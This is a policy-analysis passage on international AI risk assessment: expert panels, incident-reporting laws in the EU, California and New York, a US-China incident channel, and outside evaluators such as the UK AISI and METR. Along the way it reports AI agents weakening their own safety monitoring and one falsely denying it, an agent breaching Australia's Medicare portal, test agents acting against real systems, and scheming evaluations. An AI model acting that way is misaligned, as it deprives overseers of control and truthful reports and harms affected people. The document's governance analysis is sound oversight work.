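The older report originated at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, near London, in November 2023. The British government commissioned it with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Britain alone set the procedures, and it gave the chair, Bengio, full editorial control. Most of the countries involved were high-income.

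For the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio's page on the report. Australia's adviser was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report. Governments therefore choose who comments on this report, which they do not do for the UN panel, but they have no say over the final text in either case.

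The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to make it safer. It leaves out narrower systems such as facial recognition and says little about benefits. Ireland's adviser dissented from the 2024 interim version because its tone was "excessively negative". The narrow scope makes the report easier to keep current, and the team also publishes updates between editions. The second update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in November 2025, three months before the new edition.

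According to Pouget and colleagues, the first report used only published sources and had no way to take in secret or proprietary data. It included some work that had not been peer reviewed, because important AI research often appears first outside peer-reviewed journals. This helps the report keep up with new research, but its writers, like the UN panel, could not study what companies kept to themselves.

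The two projects also overlap, despite their separate origins. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for several central points, including the one about developers' goodwill. Governments should therefore not count a claim made in both reports as two independent findings.

### Should governments approve the text?

Scientists write the long report of an IPCC assessment from peer-reviewed research. Representatives of 195 member states must then approve the most widely read part, the summary for policymakers, line by line. Pouget and colleagues credit this process with the findings' high level of political support and their direct use in national and international policy. Approving a sentence also makes it awkward for a government to dismiss it later.

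The IPCC's process is slow and may make its reports less candid. An assessment typically takes five to seven years. If an AI assessment on that schedule had begun when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it would appear between 2028 and 2030. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise. Pouget and colleagues think this risk is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for example in judging how likely a future scenario is. Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns such judgments. It is very hard to imagine 195 governments, including the United States, agreeing within two months on a brief about the failures of a leading American company.

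IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, has a milder form of government review. Its member states help decide what an assessment will cover and then approve the summary, typically with less scrutiny of each line. Governments could help choose the questions for an AI report without having a say over its findings.

Pouget and colleagues, writing after a workshop of experts in July 2024, concluded that no single process could be inclusive, fast and scientifically rigorous, so they recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate body led by independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. They suggested three possible hosts for the annual assessment: the emerging network of national AI safety institutes, whose future was uncertain; the OECD, which is exclusive; and the International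 Science Council, which has weaker funding.

Against this advice, the UN created its own scientist-led panel. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The concern about dilution has proved only partly justified. The *Preliminary Report* covers farming and education as well as frontier risks, but the September brief covers only frontier risks. It is too early to judge the concern about legitimacy. The United States still opposes global governance of AI, and it seems doubtful that a chance to edit the panel's summary would have changed its position.

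Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, sought a compromise while diplomats were still negotiating. Their panel would have had an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government, and four working groups of about the same size, each with up to three people who had ties to industry. A council of 40 member states would have reviewed the annual report. Any state could have added a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording would have required a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 members voted. Neither the United States nor China could therefore have rewritten or blocked a finding alone.

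The best part of the proposal is that the working groups would have published their own reports as preliminary drafts before the council voted on the annual report. Anyone could then have compared the two and seen what the governments had changed or weakened. The process would still have kept much of the IPCC's political value. The UN could adopt this sequence when it reviews the panel's terms, although many governments would probably object to a public record of their edits.

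### Who collects the data?

A panel also has to decide where to get its facts. After the founding resolution passed, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a former research lead for the UN's advisory body on AI, described four arrangements that the UN has used for other risks (*Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Global Observatory).

| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Existing example |
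|---|---|---|
| The UN | The UN, for the whole world | The IPCC |
| The UN | The UN, country by country | Food security monitoring, which can trigger action when hunger passes a set level |
| National bodies | National bodies first; the UN then combines their results | The World Health Organization's monitoring of epidemic risks |
| The UN | National bodies | The World Bank's online portal of climate data |

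Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to begin with the first arrangement, which it has done, and suggested that it later add the second and third. An observatory, such as those the OECD and UNESCO run, could study individual countries for the panel. She also wanted the panel to use the same method every year, so that governments could see whether their policies were reducing the risk. Keeping the same method will be difficult if the tests of AI capabilities become outdated as quickly as FrontierMath has.

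National reporting would work less well for AI than for epidemics, because every country has patients and some kind of health service but only a few have frontier developers. Most governments could report how people use imported models and what harm results, but they could report nothing about a model still in development in California or Hangzhou. Even the governments of countries that host developers would know only what their laws required companies to disclose.

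All four arrangements depend on the UN or a government obtaining the facts, but AI companies hold most of them. For the Hugging Face brief, by contrast, an outside evaluator went into the company and published what it found, and the panel then assessed those findings for governments. This worked because OpenAI agreed to it. If developers had to let in an independent evaluator after every serious incident and allow it to publish its findings, the panel could count on such evidence without having to inspect companies itself.

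## Reporting rules already in force

The European Union and California already require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Anyone drafting an international reporting duty can start from these laws, because they specify what counts as an incident, who must be told and how quickly. The laws differ on these points, and none requires anyone to warn a foreign government.

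### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 55, developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

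The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more precise. Signatories must send a first report within:

- **two days** if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure
- **five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights
- **ten days** for a death
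- **fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A developer can take five times as long to report a death as a power failure. Speed matters more for a power failure because the grid may still be getting worse when the report arrives. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first report can therefore contain little detail. The developer adds to it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Together these reports cover what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved, how the developer responded and what caused the incident.

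Signatories also report when nothing has gone wrong. By the time they release a model, they normally give the AI Office a model report, which describes the model, the risks they examined, the tests they ran and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must update the report if new evidence undermines that reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Signatories also write a general safety framework, review it every 12 months, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026). An international body would need similar model reports to tell whether an incident involved a danger that the developer had tested for and dismissed.

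The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act delayed this power until August 2026. The fines are for breaches of the Act, not the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and colleagues, stresses that the EU's most detailed rules for models bind only the companies that sign the Code. If a company that had not signed took three weeks to report a cyberattack, the AI Office would have to argue that the delay was "undue". The Code's five-day deadline would be a useful benchmark, but it would not be decisive.

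### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law defines this as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways.
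- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt or loses property. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases that come close to it. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence. California's reporting duty would depend on whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

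The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them.

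The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from the larger developers. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the sum matters less than the bad publicity of a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including its narrower list of incidents, so the 72-hour deadline will seldom apply.

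Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU Act by Gomez and colleagues, which found three gaps in both. Neither law counts related incidents together when each is too small to report alone. Neither requires reports of near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't) or lets anyone escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible.

### The G7's voluntary reports

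The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Organisations answer the same seven-part questionnaire, which covers topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers and invites annual updates.

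Twenty organisations took part in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the framework reached several of the most important American developers within months. But organisations face no penalty for staying away or leaving something out, and the OECD does not check their answers. The questions also cover how a company deals with incidents in general, so a company could answer them fully and honestly without mentioning any specific incident.

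An international body could still reuse the questionnaire as an annual declaration, because companies and governments already accept it and a common format makes answers easier to compare. Incidents would need a separate form and a much shorter deadline.

### How common such duties are elsewhere

Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting rules in twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions, meaning places that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer of their own. They counted the EU as one of the twenty and left out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They accepted only original texts, not summaries, and used AI to help with much of the extraction. They made a separate record for each relevant section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill. If they completed a search of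 a jurisdiction and found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence", so that readers could distinguish it from a jurisdiction nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

The search found 101 instruments. For serious incidents, it found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting and confirmed 78 cases with no such provision. Eight jurisdictions have none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own and rely on EU law.

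Most existing provisions are weak. Schwab and colleagues consider a reporting duty unenforceable unless it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions, only six set a fixed deadline, 19 mention no consequence, and just three have both a fixed deadline and a consequence. Two of these three are EU rules on AI systems, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with the generative AI they use. Article 55, the EU's main rule for frontier models, is not among them because it has no fixed deadline.

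Nine provisions apply to the companies that build models. Three of them, all European, are binding and in force. In the other nineteen jurisdictions, domestic law does not require any developer to report a serious AI incident.

Many countries have instead added AI to reporting systems they already had. Indian cybersecurity guidelines set a six-hour reporting deadline and mention AI-assisted attacks. South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on developers, but the country's incident rule is in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies. One advantage of using existing systems is that regulators already know the companies and have power over them. However, these systems keep their old reporting triggers, so companies may not have to report an AI failure to anyone if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money.

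These figures are good evidence of what the rules require, but not of whether anyone obeys them. The sample is not random, and the researchers took their definitions partly from EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. The study also leaves out defence and national security. Even so, it is hard to dispute that an international body relying on governments to forward incident reports would receive few from most of these countries.

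Every rule in the sample requires an organisation to report on its own model, service or institution. None of them makes anyone responsible for reading reports from different developers together. An international body could do that even without inspectors.

### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have started to build their own arrangement. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for incidents.

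The U.S. and Chinese governments published very short texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a further exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council's version refers to "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026".

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text did not adopt it. The difference doesn't matter if the term is only a new label, but if an official later gave it its usual meaning of AI far beyond human ability, the American wording would exclude every incident so far.

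Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The Associated Press called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that time had been short and that negotiators had put off the specifics until November. They still had to decide which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. The article also called for a shared definition of "major risk", without which the other rules would mean little. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that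 his state could move first and build trust while the federal government took longer. California already has a working definition and a 15-day reporting deadline.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents and said he expected the dialogue to cover testing before release and human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Each government would warn the other about its own country's models. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

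It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That was a meeting of leaders, not the promised dialogue between officials. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as set for November, and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

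The United States and China have so far only agreed to set up the channel. It could still become important, because the two governments oversee most frontier developers and could warn each other without a treaty. Other countries are not included, so if an American AI agent damaged systems in Brazil, China might hear about it from the United States before Brazil did.

### One breach, six sets of rules

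In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach on 15 June. The date is invented, but it allows a comparison of the deadlines.

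| Rules | Did they cover the breach? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Possibly | 20 June, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
| California | Probably not | 30 June, if it qualified | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | No, since the law takes effect in 2027 | 18 June, if the law had applied and the breach qualified | Department of Financial Services |
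| G7 framework | No duty to report single incidents | None | The OECD publishes annual answers |
| Australia's AI guidance | Not binding | None | No compulsory report |
| US-China channel | No, since it did not exist yet | None set | The Chinese government |

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report, but a lawyer for OpenAI would have several arguments against reporting. The AI Act governs models on the European market, and the agent might have been running on one that OpenAI had not released. The harm occurred in Australia, while the Act is mainly concerned with risks to the EU. And a breach with minor effects may not count as "serious". If OpenAI had reported anyway, the AI Office would not have had to tell the Australian government. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement.

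The breach did not cause injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, so in California it could have qualified only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The Office of Emergency Services could then have passed the report to the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

Australia's own rules could not fill the gap. Schwab and colleagues found only two Australian provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, and the one that applies to developers is non-binding guidance. Ordinary data-breach law requires whoever holds the data to report a breach, but the agency that ran the portal hadn't noticed the break-in, so it could not report it.

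If OpenAI did know on 15 June, at least 78 days passed before the government found out. Even California's 15-day deadline would have been much faster, provided that the right people received the report. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in a later review, a shorter deadline would not have helped, because every deadline runs from when the developer finds out. A reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to keep records of what agents do and to review them promptly, because otherwise a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

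### Choices for an international body

An international body could receive reports directly from companies or through governments. The chemical weapons inspectors receive theirs through governments, and governments will prefer this method because it leaves them in control. But the Medicare case shows the weakness of relying on the developer's home state, which may have no duty to collect the report or may not want to embarrass a national champion. A developer could instead send the same form at the same time to its own regulator, the international body and the government of any country where the incident caused harm. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a partial precedent, since it requires a state to promptly notify other states that may be affected by a release of radiation. Until a treaty exists, California, New York and the EU could achieve part of this by telling their regulators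 to forward reports to affected countries.

Confidentiality is easier to settle if the body separates warnings from public accounts. An early report may describe an unfixed security hole, so publishing it at once would help attackers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Yearly summaries are too slow for AI, and anonymising them does little to hide which company was involved when only a handful build frontier models. It would be better to warn affected governments and other developers within days, then publish a named account once the hole is closed, with a fixed limit on how long a company can delay publication.

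Existing law provides the least information about near misses, the events from which an international body could learn the most. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them, although their search focused on actual harm and could have missed one. The EU's Code defines a near miss, but a signatory has to act on one only if it undermines the company's case that the model is acceptably safe. On paper, South Korea's financial guidelines go further by requiring a report if there is even a concern that an AI incident could threaten the financial system. Gomez and colleagues identify the underlying problem, which is that the developers who can see the warning signs also decide whether to pass them on.

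Near misses are also common. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had separately published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. These disclosures are welcome, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so nobody can use them to tell whether its agents misbehave more often than a competitor's.

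A two-part rule would keep trivial reports from swamping the body. If an agent reached a system outside the developer's control, the developer would report the incident individually within days, even if the agent did no damage. This would have covered both the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. For everything less serious, the developer would send quarterly counts by type of behaviour, along with the amount of agent activity so that the body could calculate rates.

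Companies will report more if doing so doesn't automatically lead to punishment. India's guidelines propose a national AI incident database with no threat of penalties. In American aviation, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. AI developers should get similar treatment for near misses they report on time. They should still be liable for actual damage, and a company that hides an incident should face a larger penalty than one that reports it.

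Employees also need protection, since they may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report something. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. New York left whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act. None of these laws clearly protects an engineer in San Francisco who wants to alert an international body, because SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Countries that set up such a body would have to add it to the list of protected recipients.

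## Evaluators already testing frontier models

Under most reporting rules, the developer has to notice a problem before others can learn of it, but outside evaluators can look for problems themselves. By late 2026, government institutes and a handful of private organisations were testing frontier models, and some evaluators were working inside the companies. Nearly all of these evaluators had access because a company had allowed it.

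### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft on its blog. AISI can test models with their cyber filters switched off, which ordinary users can't do, and it has tried to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. It publishes its own findings, but no law specifies what it must publish or what a company may ask it to leave out.

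AISI's best-known test so far used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In such a simulation, known as a cyber range, a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover from failures without human help. AISI built Zero Energy with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a weak route for models to find.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, at a median of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

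Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, but they don't show that the rate is 100%. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 3% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher than 74%.

The conditions also limit what the result means:

- **Safeguards were off.** The test measured what the models could do, and a member of the public using the released version would face filters and refusals.
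- **Nobody was defending the network.** It had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- **A set-up error helped the models.** They began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login details. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.
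- **The network was simpler than most.** It had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than this one test required. That is a fair description of their abilities, but the result doesn't establish a minimum for what they could do against a defended company, since the set-up error and the absence of defenders both made the task easier.

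Testing with safeguards off is still the right way to measure capability, because a refusal could otherwise hide an ability that someone might later unlock. But governments also need to know how well the safeguards hold, which requires a separate test. AISI tests safeguards too, and in February 2026 it described an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. An evaluation mandate that covered only one of these tests would give a misleading picture of the risk.

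The Zero Energy result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber-risk rating, "Critical". AISI had no power to require tighter safeguards, but OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the company then launched the model with them.

Most of the work in this test went into preparing the range. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, while twelve successful runs at the median cost would use only about $2,000 of computing. An international body could save its members a great deal of effort by sharing ranges, although a range loses its value if the details leak to developers and end up in training data.

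Testing has risks of its own. The ten runs in which AISI's test agents acted against real systems and people were part of a batch of 122 in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access for the batch. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring. Zero Energy ran without an internet connection.

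AISI published an account of the incident and told those affected, including GitHub, the software platform the agents had used. An international testing body should have to do the same. It would hold some of the most capable models in the world with their safeguards off. Governments would also be unlikely to trust it to collect other organisations' incident reports if it did not disclose its own incidents.

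### METR's access to Anthropic

METR worked more closely with Anthropic over the course of 2026, starting with reviews of documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. One weakness was a survey about how people used the models. Its sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence of the overall level of risk.

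METR also ran a pilot in which companies shared the models themselves. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access to each participant's most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally, then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

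In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The company wants its evaluators to hold no equity in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but METR has the deepest access and the most freedom to publish.

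According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic has no veto over their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

#### What METR found in November

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on a narrower question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models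 but did not ask to try the models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected.

The main measurement was an index that combines results from many tests. The index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

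METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate of the speed-up is useful evidence that progress has accelerated, but it is too imprecise to trigger a rule that applies at a factor of exactly two.

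METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and explain where they mattered. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

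The right to disclose redactions is the most valuable term in the arrangement because it let readers tell how much they were taking on trust. But nobody outside could check the reasoning. Anthropic was concerned that competitors would learn its methods, which is no reason to withhold the evidence from a government or an international body that can keep it confidential. A few officials could read the full version and publicly confirm that the conclusions follow from it. Chemical weapons inspectors already handle confidential industrial information under strict rules.

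#### The company's own report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

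METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated the acceleration of R&D. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because the company had tied a warning to the number. The public report left a misleading impression by omitting a doubt, though it stated nothing false, and someone who read only that version could not have noticed the omission. An international body that receives written model reports should therefore be entitled to see the private version as well, and should say publicly if the two differ materially.

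#### Is METR independent enough?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people are socially close to the people they assess, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside.

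The complaint about social ties is reasonable, but METR's record is evidence against the suggestion that it is lenient with Anthropic. METR criticised the company's reports in both May and November. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and acknowledges that companies give it access and computing credits for its research. It therefore depends on them to some extent for its operations, which is in tension with Anthropic's own definition of independence.

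The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its examiners home, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, resistance to oversight, offensive hacking and whether the model could help plan laboratory experiments. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. Apollo compared the model with its pre-release versions and with earlier OpenAI models.

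In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in tools for understanding how models work. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

Having four assessors is an advantage because they use different methods, and one may catch what another misses. But limiting each assessor to an agreed scope could be a serious weakness. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, an assessor whose agreement covered only the inner workings of a finished model might notice a sign of trouble in the network and have no right to investigate it. An international body's mandate should let evaluators follow evidence beyond the agreed scope, even if they need approval to examine the most sensitive systems.

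If an assessor finds a problem a week before a release, waiting a month to disclose it lets millions of people start using the model before they can learn about the problem.

### The American centre and the international network

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for the US government. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart and to share access, research and staff. The partnership continued after the name change, and in July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

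OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for the US government to strengthen CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. A strong national centre would supply an international body with skilled testers and methods, but it would not replace one, because other countries would still have to take American results on trust.

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

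Its joint exercises have been as much about methods for testing as about particular models. One in July 2025 looked at how to evaluate agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes can't rely on one another's results until they agree on how to test. If one lets an agent make ten attempts and another allows only one, they may report different abilities for the same model.

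The network has remained active since the United States stepped back from international AI governance. According to its own announcements, it discussed areas of agreement and open questions in evaluation in February 2026, before the AI summit in India, and met again in Seoul in July to work on best practice. The joint test of Kimi K3 appeared the same month, so the American centre was also still working with foreign institutes.

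A British-American test is evidence of a strong partnership between the two countries, but it doesn't show how much the United States contributes to the network. Britain also made separate agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. Most likely, the network has settled into exchanging methods while pairs of countries do the more sensitive testing. The network in Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would have a much larger role, overseeing binding decisions to pause development.

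### How strong is each mandate?

The weakest mandate for an evaluator is to review what a company has written, and the strongest is to decide whether a model may be released. By the autumn, METR's mandate at Anthropic had gone beyond reviewing what the company had written.

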